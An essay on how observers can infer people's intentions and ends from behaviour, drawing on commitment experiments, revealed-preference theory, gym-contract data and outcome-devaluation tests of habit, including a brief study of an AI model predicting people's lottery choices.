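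A fair test must measure desire independently of the choice that the desire is supposed to explain. We could ask people to rate the options beforehand, or give them two options designed to be equally good. Suppose someone picks one, and the other then becomes slightly better. She should switch if only the strength of her desires matters, but she may carry on with her first choice if having settled on it matters too.

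### Two restaurants on a grid

Cheng and colleagues ran a test like this, in which people used arrow keys to steer a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two restaurants. The researchers asked them to reach one in as few steps as possible and offered a bonus for doing so, without mentioning intentions. In a 1990 paper on the logic of artificial agents, Cohen and Levesque had formalised intention as choosing a goal and persisting in pursuing it. The experiment tested whether people would persist even when doing so made them worse at the game.

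The researchers compared people with a Markov decision process, a model that works out which move from each square leads to the most reward in the long run. To allow for human error, they made the model choose its moves with some randomness. The standard rule for this is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here s is the character's situation, a is a possible move, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the model expects after making that move. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available moves a′, so the probabilities add up to one. β controls the randomness, and when it is large the model nearly always makes the best move. If two moves have the same Q, they have the same probability whatever β is. The probabilities also don't depend on where the character was heading a moment ago, so having set off towards a restaurant doesn't in itself make the model more likely to keep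 going there.

Fifty students played ten rounds of the first experiment. They knew that each step had a 10 per cent chance of a random drift, which would push the character into a neighbouring square. In the last round, the program controlled the drift. As soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character one square in the opposite direction, leaving the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. Thirty-five of the 50 players went to it anyway, while the model did so in none of its 50 runs. None of the players reported noticing anything odd about that round. Random drifts had the same effect 14 times in earlier rounds, and players kept to the original restaurant in 12 of those cases.

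Players who set off to the left may have just liked the left a little better, and a slight preference could outweigh two steps without any commitment. But if preference alone explained their persistence, we might expect the players who showed their choice early to be the most persistent. Instead, the longer players took to reveal where they were going, the more likely they were to stick to it, and each additional step raised the odds by about 22 per cent.

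The second experiment looked for what the researchers call "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. Twenty people played 289 rounds on maps with barriers. On most maps they came to a crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and the other left both within reach. Neither path was longer, so the model favoured neither. When the crossroads came at the start or after one step, people took the path to a single restaurant about 43 or 44 per cent of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. The figure was 65 per cent after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six.

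In the final round, a staged drift moved the character to a point equally far from both restaurants, so keeping to the original choice required no extra travel. Nineteen of the 20 players kept to it, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the model.

A preference for one restaurant wouldn't explain the behaviour at the crossroads, because both paths reached the preferred restaurant equally quickly. The shape of the barriers might have made one path look more inviting, so the researchers ran another version online with 61 people. Players took the path to a single restaurant 64 per cent of the time after four steps, but only 34 per cent of the time at the start. Half of the players had maps with the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths left both restaurants within reach. Their choices didn't differ from chance. People seem to have kept their options open until they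 decided, and then preferred to get rid of the alternative.

In the last experiment, on "temporal leap", 20 people played a game like Pac-Man with two dots on the screen. Whenever a player ate one, a new dot appeared and the other stayed where it was. If players had already planned to eat the remaining dot next, they should have favoured it over the new one. When the two were equally far away, players had about a 57 per cent chance of choosing the old dot, and they started towards old dots sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for new dots. They chose the old dot in 17 per cent of rounds when it was five steps farther away than the new one, compared with 4 per cent for the new dot when it was five steps farther away.

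This is the weakest of the results. The old dot had been on the screen longer, so players may have been quicker to head for it because they had already seen where it was, rather than because they had planned to go there. Most of the time they went to the nearer dot.

### The cost of replanning and the effect of an audience

People might also stick to a plan because making a new one takes effort. Cheng and colleagues expect this to be part of the explanation but doubt that it is all of it. The map in the first experiment had no barriers, so finding a new route took little thought. They also cite a study by Chu and Schulz in which people chose between helping a hungry kitten and helping a lost one. The choice required hardly any planning, but adults and children of four to six tended to stay with their first choice even after it became the more costly one. Saving effort doesn't explain the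 crossroads very well either, since players first had to work out which path led to only one restaurant. And if that path was easier to follow, it is odd that people avoided it at the start.

In research by Zhai and colleagues, six-year-olds showed commitment much like adults', but five-year-olds did not. Children who showed more commitment also had better control over their attention and behaviour. We might have expected the opposite if persistence were only a way of avoiding effort, although the correlation could have other causes.

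Even if people stuck to their plans only to avoid the effort of replanning, that wouldn't show they had no intentions, because saving thought is one of the reasons Bratman gives for having them. This motive would matter more to an observer who wanted to know how much someone cared about an end. Suppose Joan keeps going to a gym that no longer suits her. If she switches to running as soon as a friend gives her a ready-made plan, she was probably staying at the gym to avoid the effort of making one.

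Perhaps the players just wanted to look consistent. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, reported that people committed more strongly when they acted in front of others. They give the details in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, a later paper in *Cognition*, for which they repeated the first restaurant experiment with 50 people in each of four settings.

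| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant after the staged drift |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Beside an AI player they took for a person | 88% |
| Beside a human player | 92% |
| Playing alone, with someone reading a book nearby | 86% |

A stranger with a book, who wasn't watching the screen and had nothing to do with the game, made about as much difference as another player. People took more unnecessary steps after the staged drift when they had company, because more of them went to the farther restaurant. They didn't play better, as they might have if company had simply made them try harder.

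Other players also affected which restaurant people chose. The instructions said it didn't matter if both players went to the same one, but people went to a different restaurant from the AI player in 70 per cent of rounds, and from a human player in 66 per cent. They seem to have treated a restaurant as taken once the other player was clearly heading for it. The effect on timing is less certain. The 2024 abstract says that a mere onlooker made people commit sooner, but the later paper found no difference in how quickly people's moves revealed where they were going.

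A wish to impress somebody in the room can't explain why 56 per cent of players persisted when they were alone. These players could tell which restaurant was nearer, since they ended up at the worse one less than 2 per cent of the time in the nine ordinary rounds. The original experiment found 70 per cent rather than 56, but with 50 people in each group the gap could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people first learned to commit themselves so that others could rely on them, and later carried the habit into things they do alone. If so, caring how one looks may be part of the origin of commitment. They also mention explanations that involve no audience. People may value a goal more the further they have got with it, or may stop paying attention to the alternatives once they have chosen.

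These results count against a simple model in which people do whatever promises the most reward from their current position. They don't refute Petersson, who could explain the drift results by saying that the players had acquired a desire to finish what they had started. To explain the crossroads results, he would have to add a desire to keep one's options open at first and another to close them later, and he would need evidence for each besides the behaviour they are meant to explain. Castelfranchi can explain the results more easily, because he already holds that a goal gains priority over its rivals once the agent has chosen it. The experiments give an observer good reason to think that settling on a goal changes behaviour, whether or not an intention is a separate kind of state.

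### A checklist for an observer

Someone who has adopted an end may still fail some of these checks. Their resolve may weaken, as it does with most New Year's resolutions, or they may sensibly change their plans when they learn something new.

- Does she keep going after a setback? The most useful setbacks leave some rival option slightly better, as the staged drift did. It is best to see what she does when she thinks nobody is around, since even a stranger with a book can make people more persistent. A single change of course is weak evidence that she never had the end, because 22 of the 50 people who played alone went to the other restaurant after having set off for the first.

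- Does she look for new means when the old ones fail? If the restaurant where Brian planned to propose closes down, he should start looking for another place. If he loses interest instead, he may have been more attached to the idea of that evening than to getting engaged. Talking about alternatives is cheap, so it is worth waiting to see whether he books one.

- Does she turn down options that would rule the end out? The option has to be one that she would otherwise like, and she has to know about the clash. Brian's refusal to join the expedition tells Lisa something only if he has always wanted to go on one. He might also refuse for some other reason, such as a bad knee.

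- Does she stop once she has reached the end? The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who sets out to buy poison for his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. If the man only wanted his uncle dead, he has no further use for the poison. Stopping is better evidence of what the end was than of whether the person had adopted it, because many desires also fade once people get what they want. Some ends, such as staying fit, have no finishing point, so nobody should expect Joan to stop.

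## What choices reveal and what they leave open

Lisa can watch Brian for months and talk to his friends, but economists usually have much less evidence, often only a record of what someone bought, what it cost and what else the money could have bought. They use these records to work out a revealed preference, which is a ranking of options based only on choices. If Helen buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same price, they infer that she ranks the apples at least as high. This is a good way to check whether someone's choices are consistent, but a poor way to learn their purpose.

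### From Samuelson to Afriat

Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a number representing how highly the buyer ranked them, but many doubted anyone could measure it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Samuelson tried to do without utility and rely only on restrictions on choices that anyone could observe.

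The restrictions apply to bundles of goods, such as four bags of apples together with two of pears. Bundle A is "directly revealed preferred" to bundle B if a buyer chose A when she could have afforded B. Samuelson's weak axiom is that B is then not directly revealed preferred to A, so she should choose B only when she can't afford A.

Comparisons can also form a chain. If Helen chooses A when she could have B, and B when she could have C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C, even if she has never chosen between them. If she then chose C when she could have A, her choices would form a circle without any two of them contradicting each other. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 excludes such circles. With it, the restrictions on choice had all the same consequences for demand as the utility theory Samuelson had wanted to replace.

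In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian used Afriat's results to state the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also allows for indifference. If A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then A must cost at least as much as B whenever the person chooses B. If the two cost the same, she may choose A one week and B the next.

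When people choose from ordinary budgets at fixed prices, their choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. "Well-behaved" means roughly that the person prefers more to less and doesn't prefer extremes to mixtures. Andreoni and Miller (2002) rely on this result in *Giving According to GARP*. Satisfying GARP doesn't prove that people had such a function in mind, or that only one fits their choices.

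### Two weeks at a fruit stall

Suppose Helen buys a bundle of apples and pears at the same stall two weeks in a row. The table also includes a version in which she buys the two bundles in the opposite order.

| | Price of a bag (apples, pears) | Bags she buys (apples, pears) | She pays | The other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1, £2 | 4, 2 | £8 | £10 |
| Week 2 | £2, £1 | 2, 4 | £8 | £10 |
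| Week 1, swapped | £1, £2 | 2, 4 | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2, swapped | £2, £1 | 4, 2 | £10 | £8 |

In the original version, Helen pays 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8 in the first week. The other bundle would have cost 2 × £1 + 4 × £2 = £10, so she couldn't have bought it if £8 was all she had to spend. The same is true in the second week, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and her choices are consistent. One utility function that fits them is the number of bags of apples multiplied by the number of bags of pears. With £8 to spend, a buyer maximises this product by spending £4 on each fruit, as Helen did both times.

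In the swapped version, she chooses each bundle in the week when the other is £2 cheaper. Each is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which violates both the weak axiom and GARP. No ranking that places more fruit above less could have led to both choices.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. We multiply each budget by a fraction e, so that A counts as revealed preferred to B only if B cost no more than e times what the person paid for A. The index is the largest e at which the violation disappears. Helen paid £10 when the alternative cost £8, so the violation remains while e is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the alternative costs the same as the reduced budget, and GARP allows ties. Her index is therefore 0.8, and we could say that she got up to a fifth less from her money than a consistent buyer would have. Andreoni and Miller say there is no natural cut-off,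 but they follow Varian in treating an index below 0.95 as a serious violation.

It also matters how easily someone could have failed the test. Suppose Helen had £8 each week and chose at random among all the ways of spending it. She would violate the axioms only if she could have afforded her first purchase in the second week and her second purchase in the first. Each has a one in three chance, so she would fail only one time in nine. Passing such an easy test is very weak evidence that her preferences are stable.

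### Who the fruit is for

One explanation of Helen's consistent purchases is that she likes both fruits and buys more of whichever is cheaper. But she would buy exactly the same bags if she couldn't stand fruit and had promised a housebound neighbour that she would spend £8 a week at the stall, half on apples and half on pears.

Observing Helen's purchases for more weeks at different prices wouldn't tell the two explanations apart. Spending half the money on each fruit always maximises the product of the two quantities, so her purchases would keep fitting the same utility function if she were only keeping her promise. Her revealed want is the same in both cases, since she is disposed to buy these bundles at these prices. But her end is to eat the fruit in one case and to keep her promise in the other. Seeing what she buys after her neighbour goes into hospital would be more useful.

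Andreoni and Miller's experiment has the same limitation, although their test was much harder to pass by chance. They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. A token might be worth one point if kept and two if given away, and each point was worth ten cents. They varied the token values to change the price of giving. Most students faced eight such problems, and those in the last session faced eleven. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78 per cent violated the axioms on the eight problems and 95 per cent on the eleven.

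Only 18 of the real students violated any of the axioms, and only three had an index below 0.95. The lowest was 0.83, slightly better than Helen's in the swapped version. Forty students always kept everything. Another 25 always gave themselves and the stranger equal payoffs, and 11 gave each token to whichever person it was worth more to. Each of these patterns fits a standard utility function exactly.

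The students' generosity was therefore systematic, and an observer could use it to predict how they would respond to a new price. Their reasons are harder to infer. Someone who always divides the money equally may enjoy the thought of a stranger doing well, or may want to keep more but think that equal shares are fair. In the last session, students could also give up some of their own money to reduce what the other person got. In one problem they could cut the value of a point from ten cents to six, which would cost them 40 cents and the other person $5.20. Andreoni and Miller found that 23 per cent had preferences of this kind, which they describe as jealousy or spite. But a student who disliked inequality could have made the same choice without any ill will towards the stranger.

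### Promises and last apples

Amartya Sen made this kind of motive central to his criticism of economics in "Rational Fools" (1977), where he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Bratman used the word differently, for how firmly someone keeps to an intention. In Sen's sense, people act from commitment when they choose something they expect to leave them worse off than an alternative would. Helen does this when she spends her money on her neighbour's pears, if breaking her promise wouldn't make her feel worse.

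As a defender of revealed preference can point out, the axioms don't require people to be selfish, so a preference for keeping promises can satisfy them as well as any other. Sen objects to the further step of reading the ranking as a measure of what is good for Helen. His objection also applies to treating the ranking as a list of her desires, since in this case she has no desire for fruit.

In Sen's other example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without, and she goes without. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. This violates the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, although both options are available each time. But anyone who knows that it is rude to take the last apple can see that her choices are sensible.

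The usual answer is to describe her options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, so the guest never reversed a preference. This answer works well here, but an observer who can redescribe options at will can make anyone look consistent. Helen's swapped purchases would stop being a violation if "pears in a week when pears are expensive" counted as a different good from ordinary pears. The observer needs some reason for the new description besides the choices it is meant to explain. If the guest also leaves the last biscuit and the last slice of cake, it is reasonable to explain her choice of apple by manners.

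### Choices based on false beliefs

Hausman's main objection to revealed preference in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) is that preferences affect choices only through beliefs. His example is Romeo, who kills himself when he could have lived with Juliet. Romeo's choice alone suggests that he preferred death to a life with her, but he believed she was already dead.

Saying that Romeo preferred death to life without Juliet ranks the options as he saw them, so we have to know what he believed, and we can't infer that from his choice. Helen's swapped purchases could have a similar explanation. If the stallholder had put the price labels on the wrong crates, a woman who wanted to spend £4 on each fruit would have bought exactly the bundles in the swapped rows. She would have expected to pay £8, so her surprise at being asked for £10 would be better evidence than what she bought.

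Observers who know about a person's mistaken belief can sometimes infer what the person prefers from the choices he or she makes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a man who has just seen a coin come up heads six times. He chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he would choose the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a run of heads makes tails more likely, he must like blueberries more, since he has chosen what he thinks is the better chance of getting them. But observers have to identify the mistake correctly, because a man who thought that runs tend to continue, and who liked huckleberries more, would make the same choices.

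People can also be wrong about what they will do. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay a flat monthly fee, usually between $70 and $85, or buy ten visits for $100. Someone who expects to go only four or five times a month would save money with the ten-visit pass. Yet the 866 members who took out a monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer paid an average of $17.27 a visit in their first six months. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same number of visits at $10 each. Early joiners lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 spent.

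An economist who saw only the contracts would have concluded that these members went at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several other reasons for choosing the monthly fee. Members may dislike paying at each visit, or may have wanted the only extra benefit, the option to rent an overnight locker. But fewer than one in ten ever rented one, and leaving them out did not change the result. Some members may have known that they would be lazy and paid in advance so that each visit would seem free. If so, the contract was a way to keep a resolution, and the extra cost per visit might have been worth paying.

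DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence explains the results best. Health club members surveyed in a shopping mall predicted that they would make 9.5 visits the following month, while members in the attendance records averaged 4.17. The comparison is rough because the survey was small and covered different people. But monthly members also waited more than two full months, on average, between their last visit and cancelling. Overestimating how soon they would cancel could explain this delay, whereas wanting each visit to feel free wouldn't. Sales pressure could also account for most of the findings, though not for the optimistic predictions.

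Joan may therefore have sincerely resolved to get fit and been wrong about how often she would go. Her contract does not show that she prefers three evenings a week at the gym to three on the sofa.

### Whether preferences are more than patterns of choice

Some economists would say that questions about Helen's motives fall outside economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in a 2008 defence of what they call "mindless economics", hold that choices are the only evidence economists should use and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that someone could accept the first claim, which is about evidence, and reject the second, which is about what a theory means. Archaeologists, for example, have to rely on pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people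 lived.

Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real mental states. Their first premise is that our best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs. Their second is that scientists should believe in whatever their best theories refer to, as physicists believe in electrons, unless they have special reasons to doubt those theories. They think this applies to economists too, because economics is a normal science. The first premise relies on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. For Dietrich and List, a preference is whatever plays the role of directing an agent's actions.

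This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks preferences can't exist because nobody can see them. It doesn't help much with Helen, though, since a liking for fruit and a resolve to keep a promise can both direct her actions. The argument is more useful for deciding what counts as evidence. If her choices are effects of something in her mind, there is no reason to ignore its other effects, including what she says about it.

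Several philosophers have recently defended the view that preferences in economics are just patterns of choice. Johanna Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, and tea before an important meeting because she wants to keep calm. To fit this into one consistent ranking, an economist has to use options as detailed as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes this detailed. On an ordinary day the woman just wants a coffee, without considering whether she has a meeting. Thoma concludes that the ranking is better understood as a summary of what she does.

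Beck replies that a preference doesn't have to be a conscious attitude. It could be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on one day and tea on another. An economist who had seen her only on quiet days might assign a higher utility to coffee on every occasion. This would summarise the observed choices perfectly but misdescribe the mechanism. Beck thinks this counts against treating the ranking as a mere summary. It is less of a problem for philosophers who count what someone *would* choose as part of the pattern, because they can also say that the economist got her preferences wrong.

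Thoma also addresses the problem of belief. She proposes describing options as the agent sees them, including any feature that would change the agent's choice if she believed it was there. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. On this proposal, Sam chose avocado. Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choice only because she cares about it, so Thoma is relying on information about motives without calling it that. An observer can run Thoma's test without knowing Sam's motives in advance, but the results will be evidence of what Sam cares about, as Beck says.

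The hardest objection to answer is that if a preference is just a pattern of choices, it can't seem to explain them causally. "She chose coffee because she prefers it" would seem to mean that she chose coffee because she chose coffee. Kate Vredenburgh suggests a reply based on a theory on which one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. On this theory, one choice might explain another. For example, someone who chooses coffee over tea will usually also choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea.

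Beck asks what would happen if we changed only the first choice. He mentions the lemonade vendor in the film *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with another one. If our coffee drinker similarly reached for the coffee but picked up the tea, she would still choose the coin toss for coffee. So the first choice didn't cause the second, and something else must have caused both. Defenders of the theory could say that the circumstances cause the choice. But the circumstances often have to include what the person expects others to do, and expectations are the sort of mental state the theory was meant to avoid.

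Christopher Clarke points out that "preference" is a technical term in economics and needn't mean what it does elsewhere. Economists who only want to predict how much coffee a town will buy can reasonably use the word for a pattern of choices. Someone trying to find out what a particular woman is trying to achieve needs to know what produces the pattern, and for that purpose Beck's argument is stronger.

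### Showing and stating

Asking people what they want might reveal more than observing their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which approach better helped an AI agent predict someone's choices. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions describing how they liked to choose. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Each then predicted what the person would choose from 13 new pairs. The participants also chose from the new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to check the predictions.

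The copy that had seen the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the one with the written instructions 71 per cent. The difference is statistically clear but small, especially as a copy with no information about the person was right 65 per cent of the time. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices was right 75 per cent of the time. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs.

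The problem seems to be that people find their preferences hard to put into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's choices, the predictions improved to 73 per cent. Choices had the biggest advantage among people who broke the rules of expected utility theory, under which people weigh each outcome by its probability. For example, someone might choose a sure sum over an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but choose a 20 per cent chance of the larger sum over a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so switching violates the theory.

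Choices gave more accurate predictions than written instructions for 46 per cent of people, and less accurate ones for 28 per cent. The two tied for the rest. When asked which copy should decide for them, only 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance.

Ellis and Huang's result does not show that choices are a better guide to what people want in general. They measured success by further choices of the same kind, so anything that affected both sets of choices counted in favour of the first copy. If someone had misread the lotteries in the same way twice, predicting the second misreading would have counted as a success. Ellis and Huang say that it would be harder to judge an agent when people's choices and words differ, for example because people give in to temptation. An AI agent that had seen Joan spend her last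 fifty evenings on the sofa would probably plan another evening there, while one that had read her New Year's resolutions would book her a place at the gym. We could not tell which agent served her better without knowing what she was trying to achieve.

### After the test

When someone's choices are consistent, an observer should check how easily they could have been inconsistent. If they easily could have been, the observer can reasonably use the ranking to predict choices of the same kind. To find out what the choices were for, the observer needs a change that would matter to one possible end and not to the others, like the broken sauna in Joan's case. For Helen, that change would be her neighbour going away, not another week of different prices. Asking her is also worthwhile, because although people may be bad at describing their attitude to risk, a promise to a neighbour is much easier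 to report.

If the choices are inconsistent, the size of the violation matters. One of Andreoni and Miller's students had an index of 0.98, which could be a slip with the calculator. With an index like Helen's, the observer should ask what might have changed between the two choices. She may have misread the prices or been shopping for someone else the second time, or her tastes may have changed. Each would leave some trace outside the list of purchases, such as a complaint at the till or a different name on the shopping list. Without such a trace, the observer should leave the violation in the record.

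Another approach is to correct the choices for mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists, and Hausman too, for treating inconsistent choices as if a rational agent inside the person had true preferences that mistakes then distorted. Joan pays for the gym and stays at home. An economist could call the contract her true preference and staying at home a mistake, or the other way round, and her choices so far fit either account. They also fit a woman who is drawn to the sofa and has resolved to get fit, but has no consistent ranking of the two. A friend could show her what she is paying per visit. If she then switches to a ten-visit pass and uses it, she was probably wrong about her own habits and still wants to get fit.

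## How to check whether behaviour is aimed at its outcome

Martin buys a newspaper at the station every morning. An observer could predict his purchases for years without noticing that he had stopped reading the paper. If he buys one only because the kiosk is on the way to his platform, he has a revealed want for newspapers but no end that they serve. To find out whether he has such an end, the observer needs to make the paper worthless to him and see whether he still buys it. Psychologists have used this kind of test on rats since about 1980.

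### The outcome-devaluation test

The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. She then takes it back to its home cage and puts it off the pellets, either by letting it eat them until it wants no more or by making it sick after it has eaten some. Finally, she returns it to the lever and counts how often it presses, without giving it any food.

The rat is made sick away from the lever because otherwise it might avoid the lever without any thought of the pellets. No pellets arrive during the test because even a rat that had been pressing blindly could learn from them that pressing now led to something nasty, and slow down. With both possibilities ruled out, a rat that presses less must already know that pressing brings these pellets, and must want them less than before. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) cites a proposal by Heyes and Dickinson that an action is goal-directed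 only if the agent shows signs of both this kind of knowledge and this kind of desire.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments of this kind. Their rats worked for one food and received another regardless of what they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other to the free food. When tested, the first group pressed the lever less than the second. General queasiness can't explain the difference, because both groups had an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

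In 1982 Adams found that practice affects whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they have developed an aversion to. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after developing the aversion, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats with no aversion. Psychologists call the second group's behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action whatever the agent now thinks of its result.

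A rat can also fail the test without having a habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry didn't reduce their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. They apparently had to learn from experience that the pellets are worth less when they are less hungry. Until then, a rat might press in order to get pellets that it would hardly enjoy.

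Passing the test doesn't settle what is going on inside the animal either. Hommel warns that a goal may exist mainly in the observer's mind, as a convenient summary of complicated movements. He cites Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which have a few simple parts and respond to things like light, though people would probably credit them with aims and feelings. Hommel still thinks that human agents represent the results of their actions. For example, brain areas that respond to faces become active before people make a movement that brings up a picture of a face. He admits that this activity could be a by-product that doesn't help cause the movement.

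### Why people are harder to test

For years, only one laboratory experiment had shown the effect of long training in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce a training effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students could avoid an unpleasant shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal in time. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to it. The group with more practice was no more likely to go on pressing the useless pedal.

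Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*), and a group led by Rani Gera repeated it with brain scans. Neither group found that longer training made a difference. In both studies, most people hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, however long they had trained, and both groups suggested that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit.

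Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they could have been earning some for later. In the researchers' version, 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount of money. The students then got a message that gold would now reduce their pay. Most pressed much less for gold, and those with three days of training adapted at least as well as those with one. Nearly everyone now rated gold well below diamonds, but the students who adapted least tended to dislike it less than the others, perhaps because some of them had misunderstood the message.

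Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found that people whose liking for the snack had dropped least also changed their behaviour least. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28, so a smaller drop in liking probably doesn't explain every case of persistence. But the finding casts doubt on the interpretation that most people in those studies formed a habit in a day.

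Habits may need more time and a more natural setting than a laboratory allows. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) used a phone app that people could open whenever they liked to dig for gold worth real money. Each visit had a small cost. On the third or tenth day, a message in the app said that the player's warehouse was full, so further visits that day would cost money and earn nothing. According to the fitted model, visits then fell by about 88 per cent in the group with short training, and by 77 and 72 per cent in two groups with longer training. Laboratory studies had not found this smaller drop after longer training, but the difference is small, and a separate measure of how far each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training.

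People may also have habits that they suppress when they have time to think. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that when people responded within about a second, they leaned towards behaviour they had practised heavily, and that this bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two small groups on the same task for six days. One group then learned that some of the correct responses had been swapped. They often gave the old response when they had less than half a second to prepare, and much less often when they had longer. The other group learned that one of the outcomes was no longer worth having. Extra time reduced their mistakes only slightly, after allowing for how often people pressed at all.

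Rafei and colleagues also asked the second group which outcome went with which picture. The average score fell from 93 per cent at the start of the week to 79 per cent just before the test. People with lower scores tended to make more mistakes, although in the full sample this link could have been due to chance. Someone who has forgotten which outcome an action leads to has no reason to stop when that outcome loses its value, so her failure to stop would be weak evidence of habit.

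Another way to look for habits is to deliver the reward whether or not the person acts, and see if she stops acting. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* concludes that this works no better than devaluation. People obviously do have habits. Joan may well drive to the gym on the first Tuesday after it closes for repairs. But she will probably turn round once she sees the dark windows, and most tests give people at least that much time to notice their mistake.

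### "Wanting" without "liking"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure that something gives, from "wanting", a pull towards it that can occur without pleasure. He uses quotation marks to signal that this is a technical sense of "wanting". It differs from Davis's appetitive desire, which involves finding the thing appealing.

In *Liking versus Wanting*, Peter Carruthers summarises evidence that liking and wanting can vary separately. Rats and human babies both smack their lips at pleasant tastes. Stimulating one part of a rat's brain makes it smack its lips more without eating more, while stimulating another part makes it eat more and work harder for food without any further sign of pleasure. In some older studies, people could press a button to stimulate a nearby region of their own brains. They pressed it almost continually but showed little enjoyment, and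 mostly reported an urge to press it again.

In an experiment Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, a lever appeared in a rat's cage just before a tube squirted intensely salty water into its mouth. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. They had not tasted salt in their new state and had always disliked it before, so they couldn't have been acting on a memory of enjoying it.

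These rats adjusted at once when the value of salt to them changed, whereas Dickinson's rats had to eat the pellets before they adjusted. But nibbling the lever had never produced salt, so these rats' approach to it depended on the value of salt without being a way to get it. To show that an action is aimed at an outcome, an observer should check that the agent has some reason to think the action will bring it about.

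Richard Holton and Berridge used this distinction to explain addiction. In their view, addictive drugs make the "wanting" system oversensitive, so that a syringe or a familiar street corner can trigger a powerful craving years after the addict last took the drug. Most desires weaken when we learn that what we want is harmful or no fun, but these cravings depend little on what the addict believes about the drug. Addicts can still use self-control to resist them, so Holton and Berridge place addiction between compulsion and choice.

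Carruthers argues that these "wantings" are really goals or intentions. He compares the addict to himself playing solitaire in a break from writing. He decides that this game will be his last, then finds himself starting another, although he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy winning. He thinks we can acquire a goal in two ways. We can imagine our options and see which appeals to us, or a cue can give us a goal directly because of what we have found rewarding in the past.

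A habit is tied to particular movements and is usually easy to stop once we notice it. But an addict who can't inject a drug will gladly snort it, may make elaborate plans to get it, and becomes upset if the plans fail. This is good evidence that he is trying to get the drug rather than repeating a familiar routine.

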